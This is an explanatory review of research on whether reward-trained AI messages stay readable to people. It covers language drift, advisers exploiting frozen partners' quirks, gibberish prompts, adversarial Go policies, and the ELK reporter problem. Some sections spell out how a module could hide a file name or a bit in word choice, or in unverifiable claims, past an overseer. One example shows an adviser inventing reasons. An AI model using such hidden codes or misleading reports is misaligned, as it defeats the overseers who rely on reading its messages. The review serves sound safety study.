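A reranker that picks from 20 sampled messages can make any message at most 20 times as likely, whatever the reward and however long the training lasts. Gibberish with a probability of one in a million can therefore rise to at most 20 in a million, but under a KL penalty with a small enough β, gibberish can make up all the messages. A reranker gives less protection from fluent misuse. A message such as "about twelve words", with a probability of one in 100, would appear in about 18 per cent of sets of 20, and a reranker that favoured it could send it every time it appeared.

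The example of the tent in the tree shows the same weakness. The product reranker selected that sentence even though the captioner had never changed.

People understood the rerankers better than any of the speakers whose weights the reward had changed. Part of this advantage may come from the rerankers' input, which included both pictures, whereas the captioner with reward received only the target and could learn about distractors only indirectly, through its successes and failures. The rerankers also did better on most of the drift measures, which don't depend on the distractor, so the design probably does protect the language. It is harder to say how much the design adds to people's understanding.

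Lazaridou and colleagues also point out that a reranker can only choose among the candidates it is given, not improve them. Their captioner took the picture as input, so it tended to propose relevant sentences. A general language model with a weaker connection to the task might produce 20 useless candidates.

### "Mike has a hat"

To test whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own, the team removed the other two kinds of drift by having the product reranker choose among real human captions of the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They then let the reward change more and more of the two models.

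| Parts that learn from the reward | Co-trained listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both models' image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

The difference grew by 12 points, eight from the listener's improvement and four from people's decline. The decline is small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent with the two models developing an understanding that people did not share.

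In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed between them, but the listener picked the right one. The sentence must have carried extra information between the speaker and listener. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest it might have meant that Mike had a yellow hat, or that the target picture had darker pixels, but they did not establish which.

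No check on fluency or truth could have caught this message, and a person reading it would have discovered the problem only by trying to pick the picture. The message is also a small private code, because when a speaker can choose among several true captions, the choice can carry the one bit of information that the game requires.

The listener in this example was learning along with the speaker, so they could develop the convention together. This would not have been possible with a frozen listener.

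### The same speakers with a fixed listener

The table of co-trained speakers suggests that the fixed listener predicted people's success well when it was used to test speakers. The team then trained four of the speakers again, using the fixed listener as the source of reward.

| Speaker | People, after co-training | Fixed listener, after training with it | People, after training with the fixed listener |
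|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner with reward and KL penalty | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Mixed training, low weight on captions | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product reranker | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 88% | 87% |

When the listener was frozen, people's success rose by six points with the captioner and five with the product reranker, fell by three with the mixed speaker, and barely changed with the noisy-channel reranker. If the team again collected 400 judgements per speaker, the two gains are at the edge of what chance could produce, and the other two changes could easily be due to chance.

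A smaller gap between the listener's score and people's scores is not always an improvement. With the mixed speaker, the gap fell from 23 points to 12, but people understood the messages no better than before. The gap narrowed only because the listener's score fell from 94 to 80 per cent.

When the fixed listener was used only to evaluate the co-trained speakers, its score matched people's for both the mixed speaker (71 per cent each) and the product reranker (81 per cent each). After those speakers had trained on its rewards, its score was 12 points above people's for the mixed speaker and 7 points above for the product reranker, as would be expected from overfitting to one listener. The gap for the noisy-channel reranker was only one point, perhaps partly because its score includes the captioner's probability for each caption, which the product reranker's score here did not.

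All four speakers had some protection for their language, whether a KL penalty, human captions or a frozen captioner. The team reports no run with a fixed listener and no protection, so it is unknown whether freezing the listener alone would have prevented the collapse to "camping camping". It would probably have made that collapse less rewarding, because the fixed listener picked the right picture for only 63 per cent of the collapsed speaker's messages, ten percentage points fewer than for the original captioner's. Freezing would not have discouraged nonsense that led this listener to the right picture more often.

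### Advisers to commercial models

The 2020 speakers were small networks with a vocabulary of a few thousand words. In work first posted in 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Asawa and colleagues used full language models as advisers to much stronger models. Most of the evidence about whether the advisers' messages are readable comes from partner swaps, in which the messages go to a model that was not used in training the adviser.

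| Task and measure | Training partner | Alone → with adviser | New partner | Alone → with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 → 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 → 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Software repair, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 → 26.3 |

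On the tax task, the gain was about 18 points with the new partner, compared with 12 with the old one. That is hard to explain if the adviser had learned tricks that worked only on GPT-4.1 mini. However, the test set had only 25 tax cases, so the size of either gain is uncertain.

Kalamang is a language with very few speakers, and most models have little information about it. The adviser helped GPT-5 far less, probably because GPT-5 already scored close to a human expert's 51.6 and had less room to improve.

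On the software task, the advisers saved steps without reducing the share of problems solved. Gemini 3 Pro took 17 per cent fewer steps. The paper's abstract gives 24.6 per cent for that model, but this figure matches the fall from 19.1 to 14.4 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same adviser also saved GPT-5, a different company's model, one step out of about eight.

Swapping in GPT-5 worked less well on two tasks that depend on a user's hidden preferences. With GPT-4o mini, the model they were trained with, the advisers scored 0.94 out of 1 for matching the preferred length of a review and 0.948 for matching a student's preferred style of mathematical explanation. The same advisers improved GPT-5's results, but not to that level. Asawa and colleagues explain that training had tailored the advice to get the right responses from GPT-4o mini.

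Such tailoring could be harmless if the adviser has only learned which plain instructions GPT-4o mini follows best. But the adviser may also have learned to give instructions that differ from the result it is meant to produce, such as asking for twelve words to get ten. Both would make the advice work less well on another model, so the scores do not distinguish between them.

### What the advice looks like

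In one published example, a user called Matei wants reviews of exactly ten words. Before training, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 words and claimed that Matei liked detailed reviews. After training, it recommended "about 8-10 words" for a review of *Frankenstein* and supplied an eleven-word sample sentence. A person reading this advice would correctly expect a very short review, but might put Matei's preference slightly below ten words. One example cannot show whether training moved the number to correct for the partner's habits or whether the adviser was imprecise.

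Another user, Alex, wants 1,000 words. The trained adviser asked for a review of that length but attributed it to Alex's "preference for detailed analysis", although the task gives only the number. A reader can easily predict the partner's behaviour from this advice, but the adviser invented the reason. Training gave it no incentive to drop the invented reason, because a wrong reason doesn't lower the reward when the length is right.

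In the software example, the untrained adviser wrote a four-part plan with a sample repair and instructions for checking it. After training, it told the partner to search the code for the word "statistics" and gave the exact command. An overseer reading that message could predict the partner's next action almost perfectly but would learn very little about the steps that should follow. The adviser writes again after every five actions, so the rest of the plan may appear later, but no single message contains the whole plan.

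Asawa and colleagues call the advice interpretable because of the swaps and examples like these. The paper and its appendices report no test in which people read the advice and predicted what the partner would do. The examples are still encouraging, because none is garbled and each describes roughly what the partner should do. The swaps are weaker evidence that people can understand the advice, because some garbled prompts also work on several models.

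### Reasoning that has to stand on its own

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers would like to rely on it. But the question is usually still in the model's input when it answers, so the answer may not depend on the written reasoning. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2025) remove the question. The predictor has to produce the answer from the reasoning alone, as the summariser's reader had to predict a pupil's answers from the summary.

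The reward is the difference that training makes to the predictor:

R = log p(answer | trained reasoning) − log p(answer | untrained reasoning)

If the trained reasoning makes the right answer twice as probable as the untrained reasoning does, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

The paper's versions differ in whether the predictor is frozen. In the 2025 version, the predictor is a frozen copy of the original model and training changes only the weights that write the reasoning, so this is a module with a frozen partner. In a later version, the same trained weights write the reasoning and predict the answer from it. The predictor then adapts to the writer, as in co-training, so freezing no longer rules out a private code between them.

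With the frozen predictor, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 35.9 to 69.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the best of three runs. The other two reached 58.2 and 62.9 per cent. All three used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. In the later version, accuracy on the same problems was modestly lower when the predictor had only the reasoning (57.1 per cent) than in a comparison run where it also had the question (63.3 per cent).

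In a simpler task, a trained Mistral model had to add fifteen numbers, and it wrote out a running total after each one. The steps are correct until it adds 95 to 609 and gets 694 instead of 704. The error carries through to the final total, which is 814 instead of 824. Anyone can follow this text, so an overseer could use it to predict the wrong answer and find the line that caused it. Before training, the same model listed a different set of fifteen numbers, gave their sum as 2,314, and then produced advertising copy for a study website.

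### Whether other models can use the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's reasoning to Mistral, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and found that it became more useful to these models as training went on. They included GPT-2 because it is much smaller than the others. They argue that a small model should not be able to decode a sophisticated hidden message, so any reasoning that helps it must be fairly plain.

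That argument is reasonable, but it may establish little on mathematics problems. As training progressed, a growing share of Llama's reasoning texts contained the correct answer word for word. GPT-2 can benefit by copying the number at the end, whether or not the steps before it make sense. Its success would then show that the answer is legible, but wouldn't test whether the reasoning is.

A task based on Wikipedia avoids this problem. The model reads 200 tokens of an article and writes 50 tokens of notes, and the predictor uses those notes to continue the article for another 100 tokens. The notes are too short to contain the whole continuation. As Mistral's notes improved when scored by Mistral, they also improved when scored by Llama, which suggests that they contained ordinary information about the article. The benefit was small, however. The share of tokens that Llama predicted correctly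 from its own notes rose from 8.2 to 10.5 per cent. Llama typically predicted 16.9 per cent correctly on such passages with no notes and no earlier text, though the unusual format of the task probably accounts for much of the difference.

The later version includes an example of such notes, for an article on apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. The untrained model commented that the article's formal style might be hard for some readers. The trained model wrote "Compressed text:" followed by a condensed copy of the opening sentences. In this example, the pressure to be useful made the message plainer and more informative.

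The results on other models may not come from a frozen predictor. The later version's caption for the test between Llama and Mistral is almost the same as the earlier version's, so the runs may predate the change in method.

The team also damaged the reasoning by deleting or replacing characters and by cutting off its beginning or end. On the Wikipedia task, this hurt predictions more after training than before, so the predictor was relying on the text. A person might still use the text differently. Viteri and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle this, in which people try to predict the answer from the reasoning, but leave it to future work because of its cost.

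### Pretraining, penalties and short training

The advisers and the reasoning models share several features that could explain why their messages stay readable. Both start as pretrained language models, so they are already most likely to write ordinary sentences. They are also prompted to write ordinary text. The review adviser, for example, is instructed to give specific advice in three or four sentences.

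The training is also modest. According to the published settings, the main adviser runs used about 140 to 250 batches of 8 or 16 tasks. Viteri and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights and limited the size of each update.

Starting from a pretrained model is not enough to keep the messages readable, because the captioner that collapsed without a KL penalty was pretrained. It may well be necessary, but the speaker trained from scratch is weak evidence for that. People could not understand its messages, but its symbols had no English meaning to begin with, so this result was almost certain. That comparison also changed the vocabulary and the length of the messages.

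The KL penalty has the best evidence of causing messages to stay readable, because Lazaridou and colleagues trained the same speaker with and without it. The evidence is strong for grammar but weaker for human understanding, which improved by seven points. These results come from one small captioning model in 2020, trained with a listener that was also learning.

None of the three teams measured how well people understood the results after different amounts of training. Asawa and colleagues came closest, with a run in which they gave the review adviser a vaguer prompt that didn't mention length and trained it for 20 passes over the data instead of five. It reached the same reward of 0.941. They did not report whether its advice was still as easy to read, or whether longer training had made it depend more on GPT-4o mini's particular behavior.

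## Exploiting the partner's quirks

Asawa and colleagues compared their trained advisers with a prompt that told GPT-4o mini every user's exact preference, and the advisers earned higher rewards. Their explanation is that a model given the full list has to find the right user and apply the preference itself, whereas the adviser has already fitted the instruction to the request. But exploiting the model's quirks could produce the same result. If the model tended to write fewer words than requested, for example, an adviser could outperform the exact preference by asking for twelve words to get ten.

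A module that puts information in a form that suits the reader is adapting to its audience, but one that asks for twelve words to get ten is exploiting its partner.

### Where adaptation ends

People do both of these things. A teacher uses shorter words with a young class. Someone whose friend always arrives half an hour late writes 7:00 on that friend's invitation when dinner is at 7:30. The invitation works, and may even be kind, but it will mislead anyone else who reads it.

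One way to tell whether the module is adapting to its partner or exploiting it is to imagine a competent person who reads the message and knows what the partner can see, what it has learned and how much of a text it takes in. The module is adapting if that person would expect the partner's response from the meaning of the words. It is exploiting the partner if the person would also need to know that this partner misinterprets certain words or reacts to them in a way unrelated to their meaning.

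Suppose an adviser repeats "check the units" three times because its partner tends to skip single sentences in a long prompt. This is adaptation, because repetition is an ordinary way to stress something and a person would expect the partner to respond by checking the units. It would be exploitation if the third repetition made the partner switch to a different method of calculation.

A keyword that triggers a memorised routine is harder to judge. A programmer would expect the name "Dijkstra" in a plan to make a coding model reproduce a shortest-path program from its training data, since Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths. If "lighthouse" had the same effect through some accident of the training data, no reader could have predicted it. A word such as "contest" falls between these two cases. It might make a model write code that runs faster, because the model has learned from solutions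 to programming contests. The word's meaning explains part of the effect, so the difference between adaptation and exploitation is one of degree.

A false message may or may not exploit a partner's quirk. "An examiner will check every line" might make a partner work more carefully even though no examiner exists. A person would react in much the same way, so the message deceives the partner without exploiting a quirk. An overseer who reads it will predict the partner's behaviour correctly but wrongly believe that the examiner exists. Now suppose a partner always gets the sign of a tax credit wrong, and the module tells it that the taxpayer owes the credit. The two errors cancel, and the total is right. This is still exploitation, because an accountant who followed the same message would get the wrong total.

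Many gains don't depend on exploiting the partner's quirks. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains an adviser for frozen models, includes a booking task that the partner failed alone and passed with advice. With advice, the partner used flexibility that the user had already granted and stayed within the budget.

### A speaker with two listeners

*Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) studies adaptation in a setting where it is measurable. The setting is based on Dixit, a board game in which a player describes a picture so that some, but not all, of the other players recognise it. A speaker writes a caption, and two frozen listeners each try to pick the described picture out of four. The speaker's reward is the first listener's success minus the second's.

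Both listeners were copies of the same pretrained network, but the team changed the second one's input. In one experiment it received only the top right quarter of each picture, in another a blurred version, and in a third a grey one. The speaker had to learn about this difference from the rewards alone.

In each experiment, the captions shifted towards details that the second listener could not see clearly. A caption that began as "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "a hooded jacket" when the second listener saw blurred pictures, and "yellow" when it saw grey ones. In the grey experiment, the gap between the listeners' success rates rose from 9 to 42 percentage points with pictures of clothing, and from almost nothing to 16 points with ordinary photographs. Both listeners did worse than before on the photographs, since colour alone is a poor way to identify them.

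A person who knows that one listener cannot see colour would understand why the speaker says "yellow". The word is also true of the jacket and has its usual meaning, so this is adaptation.

The team found little drift, but its measurements leave some doubt. It scored the captions with a separate language model, where scores closer to zero mean more ordinary text. The average scores per token were as follows:

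| What the second listener saw | Reference captions | Speaker before training | Speaker after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, cropped | −5.8 | −4.2 | −7.1 |
| Clothing, blurred | −7.7 | −4.1 | −8.4 |
| Clothing, grey | −7.7 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Photographs, grey | −4.8 | −4.5 | −2.5 |

The captions became less probable in the first two experiments, but their probability ended up near that of the reference captions, which were also short phrases such as "red pullover". The apparent improvement on photographs is partly due to a fault in one of the five runs, where the speaker wrote long, repetitive captions that are easy for a language model to predict. The team used word counts and the variety of the speaker's colour words to judge whether the captions were true, and did not test the captions on people.

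The design protected the language from drift in several ways. The speaker was a pretrained captioner, and training changed less than 0.1 per cent of its weights. The language drifted more when the team trained more of the weights.

Exploitation also depended on the reward. In another version, the listeners no longer had to choose among pictures, and the speaker's reward was the difference between the two listeners' scores for how well the caption matched the target. In the grey experiments, the speaker then began to name the same colour for every picture, probably because almost any colour word fits a coloured picture better than a grey copy of it. Saying "red" would therefore raise the reward even when the jacket is blue. The original reward prevents this exploitation because a colour that the speaker names every time cannot help a listener choose between pictures.

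### A listener that is confident about nonsense

A frozen listener gave much less protection in *Calibrate your listeners!* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021). The speaker saw three computer-drawn pictures of coloured shapes, a target and two distractors, and sent up to ten tokens to help the listener pick the target. The team first trained listeners on correct captions such as "red square", then froze them and trained speakers against them. The speakers were small networks that started from random weights.

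The listener turns each picture into a vector f(i) and the message u into a vector g(u), then compares them:

L(t | u) = exp( f(i_t) · g(u) ) / Σ_k exp( f(i_k) · g(u) )

The sum runs over the three pictures, and training reduces the speaker's loss, −log L(t | u), where t is the target. The three probabilities add up to one, and the listener cannot reject a message as meaningless. It can indicate uncertainty only by giving the pictures similar probabilities. If a string of nonsense happens to produce scores of 6, 0 and 0, the listener assigns the first picture a probability of 99.5 per cent.

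The team compared a vocabulary of 15 tokens, all found in the captions, with GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 51,000. They tested each speaker with the listener it had trained with and with a held-out listener trained on other games. Guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy.

| Vocabulary | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Tokens that occur in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
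| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker's messages were almost useless to another listener. Yet with the original listener, they worked slightly better on new games than the messages of a speaker limited to 15 tokens. The speaker had therefore learned a consistent code for shapes and colours, and testing it on new games with the same listener would not have shown that another listener could barely use the code.

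The listener never changed, so the two models did not develop this code together. The listener had learned from the captions how to respond to only a few of its 51,000 tokens. It still responded to the others, in ways that depended on accidents of its training, and the speaker learned to use some of those responses.

Training with Gumbel-Softmax made this easier. The method replaces the choice of words with a smooth approximation, so backpropagation could guide the speaker towards tokens that influenced the listener.

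### Why thirty listeners worked better than one

Wang, White and colleagues blamed poor calibration, meaning that the listener's confidence did not match what the messages justified. A well-calibrated listener should be nearly certain about a caption like those in its training and should divide its probability evenly when given nonsense. The single listener was confident about both. This test is somewhat circular, because the nonsense came from a speaker trained in a way that favored messages that make a listener confident. It shows that such messages exist, but the listener might have been less sure about a random string.

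The proposed remedy was to train the speaker against the average of several listeners:

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σ_j L_j(t | u)

Each listener began with different random weights and learned from different games. All of them understood the captions, but their responses to nonsense differed.

As an invented example, suppose "red" identifies the target and every listener gives the target a probability of 0.95. The speaker's loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. If one listener gives the target a probability of 0.98 after a nonsense token, the loss with that listener is only 0.02, so training would push the speaker towards the nonsense token. But if thirty listeners all respond confidently to the token and only ten of them favour the target, the average probability of the target is about one third and the loss rises to 1.10, far higher than the loss for "red".

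Dropout is a way to get varied answers with less computation than training several networks. It switches off a random tenth of a network's internal signals on each pass, and averaging many passes imitates a group of networks. It did not help here. The dropout listener remained confident about nonsense, and its speakers still failed with held-out listeners, even when up to 30 per cent of the signals were switched off. This is probably because every pass uses the same trained weights, so the passes mostly share the same accidental responses, which differ between networks from separate training runs.

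With separately trained listeners, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed as the number of listeners increased from one to 10, 20 and 30. With 30 listeners, the share of relevant tokens rose from 1 to 48 per cent.

That still leaves about half the tokens irrelevant. The speaker also tended to repeat itself, and a relevant token can still be false. By one measure of similarity in meaning, its whole messages were closer to the correct captions than those of the speaker with one listener, but their first words were barely closer (8.5 against 8.7, where lower is better). The held-out listeners had learned from the same kind of captions as the training listeners, and no people took part. The evidence that ensembles help messages work on similar models is therefore stronger than the evidence that people can read them.

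Thirty listeners can't rule out a nonsense code either. If each responded to nonsense independently, the chance that a given nonsense message would make all thirty pick the target is (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 in 10¹⁵. But a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token messages, so an enormous number of nonsense messages would still work on every listener. The ensemble helps by making those messages hard to find.

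### Comparison with the captioners of 2020

These results look much worse than those of Lazaridou and colleagues, whose speakers remained fairly understandable to people after training with a fixed listener. Vocabulary explains a good deal of the difference. The 2020 captioner had far fewer words to choose from, and its listener had learned from human captions written in varied language. In the shapes game, changing only the vocabulary size widened the gap between the training and held-out listeners from 10 to 58 points.

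The speakers were also initialized differently. A captioner that already writes English has to move away from it before it can learn a code, and the 2020 speakers had further protection for their language. A speaker with random weights has no initial preference for "red" over any of the other 51,000 tokens, so if an unrelated token works first, nothing pushes the speaker toward the English word.

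A modern language model is a better-trained partner than the shapes listener, because nearly every token in its vocabulary appears many times in its training data. But that data still includes only a tiny fraction of the possible token combinations.

### Gibberish that works on language models

Training by reward can find useful prompts that no person would write. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small component inside a frozen language model to write prompts of two or five tokens for a second frozen model. Unlike an adviser, the component usually produced one prompt for a whole task, such as deciding whether film reviews are positive.

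On seven classification tasks, learned prompts of five tokens averaged 75.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.6 per cent for prompts written by people. In another task, GPT-2 had to turn negative sentences into positive ones, or the reverse, while keeping their content. One learned prompt for this task was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

When the team restricted the search to fluent text, the score for keeping the content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Prompts written by people scored 64.2 on average, so the restricted search missed better readable prompts. Fluency did not make the prompts clear either. One result was "I love my life (", which no reader would recognise as an instruction to rewrite a sentence.

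Much of the gibberish also worked on other models. In the film-review test, two-token prompts learned on the largest GPT-2 scored 88.1 per cent on that model and 87.8 per cent on RoBERTa-large, which has a different design. In the shapes game, accidental responses were specific to one listener. Large language models may share more of these responses because they learn from overlapping collections of text. The garbled prompts of Melamed and colleagues (2023) also suggested that such responses are shared.

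Deng and colleagues expected their module to find shortcuts in the reward too. If the reward is the probability that the partner gives to the right label, the module may learn a prompt that pushes the partner towards one label whatever the review says. They therefore based the reward on the gap in probability between the right label and the most likely wrong one, and made it much larger when the right label was the most likely. As with the speaker that named one colour for every picture, the solution was to make the reward depend on telling inputs apart.

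The models were small, and the team had not tried its method on any as large as GPT-3. The words in an adviser's message are also part of sentences that keep them in ordinary English, while these prompts had no surrounding sentence.

### Training against a fixed opponent

The board game Go, in which players exchange no messages, provides a striking example of what training can find in a fixed partner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go player. KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the attacker learned from games against it. The attacker could also query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights.

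The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the team blocked this trick, a new attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players.

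Both attackers lost to human amateurs. This is strong evidence of exploitation, because a program that had become good at Go would also beat amateurs. Like the overconfident listener, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often just one move before.

People can nevertheless understand some exploits. An expert player on the team studied the attacker's games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a leading KataGo bot. The attacking program itself won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs. Several programs shared the general weakness, but the attacker's exact moves were tailored to KataGo.

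Unlike the Go attacker, which gains when KataGo fails, an adviser gains when its partner succeeds. Training therefore gives the adviser no reason to look for the partner's blunders, though it can still find odd responses from the partner that happen to help.

### Wording instructions for robots

In a recent example from robotics, a module benefits from its partner's quirks while its messages keep their meaning. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models can behave very differently after two instructions that mean nearly the same thing. The team froze the robot's model and trained a language model to choose the wording of the instructions as the robot worked.

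Their method searches only a small part of the language. The module first learns from descriptions of robot videos to write plausible instructions for each moment. GPT-5.4 then rewrites a sequence of instructions in 16 ways, trying to preserve the meaning. The team tests the rewrites on the robot, keeps the best sequence if it beats the original instruction, and trains the module to imitate it.

The robot's quirks affect which messages are selected, but the messages still plainly describe what the robot should do. In one trial, a person took a green block back out of the blue bin. The module wrote "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot did so. An observer could have predicted this from the message, even without knowing why this wording worked better than another. But the safeguard depends on GPT-5.4 preserving the meaning and on the module writing similar instructions once it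 works alone.

Wording that helps in one scene can do harm in another, even with the same robot model. The team therefore trained a predictor of whether the module's instructions would help, and the system kept the original instruction unless the prediction exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that only about a tenth of the cases where the module had made things worse scored above it. In simulation, the share of harmful cases in which the system still used the module's wording fell from 38.9 to 9.3 per cent. Overall success was 70.9 per cent when the module always intervened and 76.0 per cent with the threshold. The limit of about a tenth is guaranteed only for scenes that resemble those used to set the threshold.

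Some robot models respond too little to language for any of this to work. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes earlier tests in which robots continued visually familiar behaviour after the instruction changed. If a message doesn't affect what the partner does, the reward cannot keep its wording accurate, and an overseer who reads it will be misled about why the robot acted. *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (2026), which trains an instruction writer for a frozen model that writes robot programs, recommends keeping the instructions visible for this reason, so that engineers can check whether each program follows its instruction.

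### Stronger partners

A stronger partner has fewer useful quirks when its strength comes from handling plain messages correctly. If it writes exactly ten words when asked for ten, the module gains nothing by asking for twelve. With a maximum reward of 1, an odd message can earn at most 1 − R(plain) more than a plain one, where R(plain) is the plain message's reward. Suppose the KL penalty has β = 0.02 and the odd message earns 1. If the plain message earns 0.80, the optimal policy can favor the odd message even when the reference model is 20,000 times less likely to write it than the plain one. If the plain message earns 0.98, the optimal policy can favor the odd message only when the reference model is at most about 2.7 times less likely to write it.

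One result from Asawa and colleagues fits this reasoning. They trained an adviser for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, but it did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's score. They concluded that the adviser had nothing to teach. The result also suggests that no easily found trick of wording would have raised the score, though this was only one run with one partner.

This protection depends on the task as well as the partner. Engineers tend to give stronger models harder work, on which plain messages again fall short. In a contest the relation is reversed. An attacker has more to gain from exploiting a stronger opponent, because it would lose nearly every game by playing normally.

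Strength also gives a partner little protection against inputs that its training never covered. In the Go experiments, an attacker trained against the latest KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but did poorly against a still earlier one. An attacker that beat the earliest of the three did poorly against both later ones. KataGo had lost some weaknesses and acquired others as it improved. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with learned prompts. In their film-review test, prompts learned on the largest GPT-2 scored 88.1 per cent on that model but 69.6 per cent on the small version, while prompts learned on the small version scored 80.5 per cent there and 83.8 per cent on the largest. The larger model still responded to prompts that worked on the smaller one, and also to others that worked less well on the smaller one.

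Giving KataGo more computation during play reduced the Go weakness but did not remove it. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo's developers also began training it on positions from the attack, and the original attacker then won none of 50 games against a new version that used little search. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against a version that used much more search, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

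## Hidden content in readable messages

A message can be easy to understand and still give the partner information that a person misses. Suppose a module has identified which of four files contains a fault that its partner has to repair. The engineers asked the module for general advice on searching, because they want the partner to find the fault on its own. The module can still pass on the file's name in three ways.

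The module can disguise the answer as advice, such as "Read the files one at a time, parser.py for example." A person reading this takes the filename for an illustration and credits the frozen model with a search that the module did.

The module can also encode information in its choice of words. For example, the choice between "begin" and "start" can encode one bit, and the choice between "carefully" and "closely" another. The sentence "Begin by reading the files carefully" then has four versions, one for each file, which all mean the same to a person. The caption "Mike has a hat" similarly conveyed information through a choice among true sentences.

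The module can also use claims that a person cannot check. An overseer usually cannot tell whether "The last programmer to edit this was in a hurry" is true. If the module includes that sentence only when the fault is in one of the first two files, the sentence's presence or absence carries one bit, and the overseer may also form a false belief.

### The diamond in the vault

Much of the theory about such codes comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it. To forecast that video correctly,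 the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but nobody watching the video would know about it.

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, published the work of three researchers. They wanted another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

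Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. They agree in every case that people understand, but when the tampering is too good for people to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

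In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce an honest reporter. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) report 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Sixteen of the winning entries propose training a reporter that is useful to another AI, and no other strategy has more than six winning entries.

### Rewarding a reporter for being useful

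A simpler idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, had already failed. It was meant to count against the human simulator, which gives the same answers for any two worlds that produce the same video. But a reporter could earn the reward by using the state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the video.

The entrants therefore wanted the reporter's answers to vary in ways that another system could use. They added an auxiliary AI that performs a task using those answers, and they rewarded the reporter for the auxiliary's success. Usually the task was to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. In other versions, the auxiliary had to predict future observations, tamper with the sensors, or defend them.

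This favours honesty only if the direct translator's answers contain information that the auxiliary lacks and the task requires. Both premises are plausible. A human simulator's answers follow from the video, so they add little for an auxiliary that can work out what people would conclude from it, whereas the direct translator can reveal the theft. The argument also assumes that the auxiliary can use this information most easily when it comes as plain, true answers. The Alignment Research Center considered this most plausible for an auxiliary with limited computing power. A story picked by random seed may in principle contain traces of the predictor's state, but recovering them could take an enormous amount of computation.

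### Phrasing as a code

The first counterexample challenges that last assumption. Two equally likely worlds produce the same video, but the diamond is gone in one of them. An auxiliary that receives "Yes" in both can only guess which world it is in. A direct translator would give it the information to distinguish them, but so would a reporter that answers "Yes" when the diamond is there and "Yes, it is" when it is gone. The auxiliary learns during training what each wording stands for, so the reporter earns the full reward even though people would read both answers as meaning that the diamond is safe.

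A reporter can do the same without synonyms by using its answers to questions people are unsure about as a code, regardless of the truth. This may carry more information than true answers would. Suppose the true answers to ten independent questions are each "yes" nine times out of ten. Because each true answer is predictable, it carries only about 0.47 bits on average, so all ten carry about 4.7 bits. Ten coded answers that are each "yes" half the time can carry 10 bits.

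The Alignment Research Center believed that channels like these are essentially always available. It gave proposals that failed on this point honourable mentions of $1,000, while prizes started at $5,000.

### Repairs, and a harder counterexample

Some entrants removed the choice of synonyms, either by reducing each answer to its meaning or by asking questions with only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another. If one answer is that the thief came through the roof, another must be that the roof has a hole. Hiding a message then takes much more computation, because the reporter can no longer choose each answer separately.

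Christiano and colleagues considered consistency checks in 2021 and doubted that they would be enough. The checks alone would establish the truth if no false story could pass them. The researchers thought this unlikely, because people often have to choose between several consistent stories and do so partly by preferring simple ones. They also suspected that finding a consistent false story could be easier than translating a very complex predictor, since the story only has to fit a human model of the world. They called this argument "very far from watertight".

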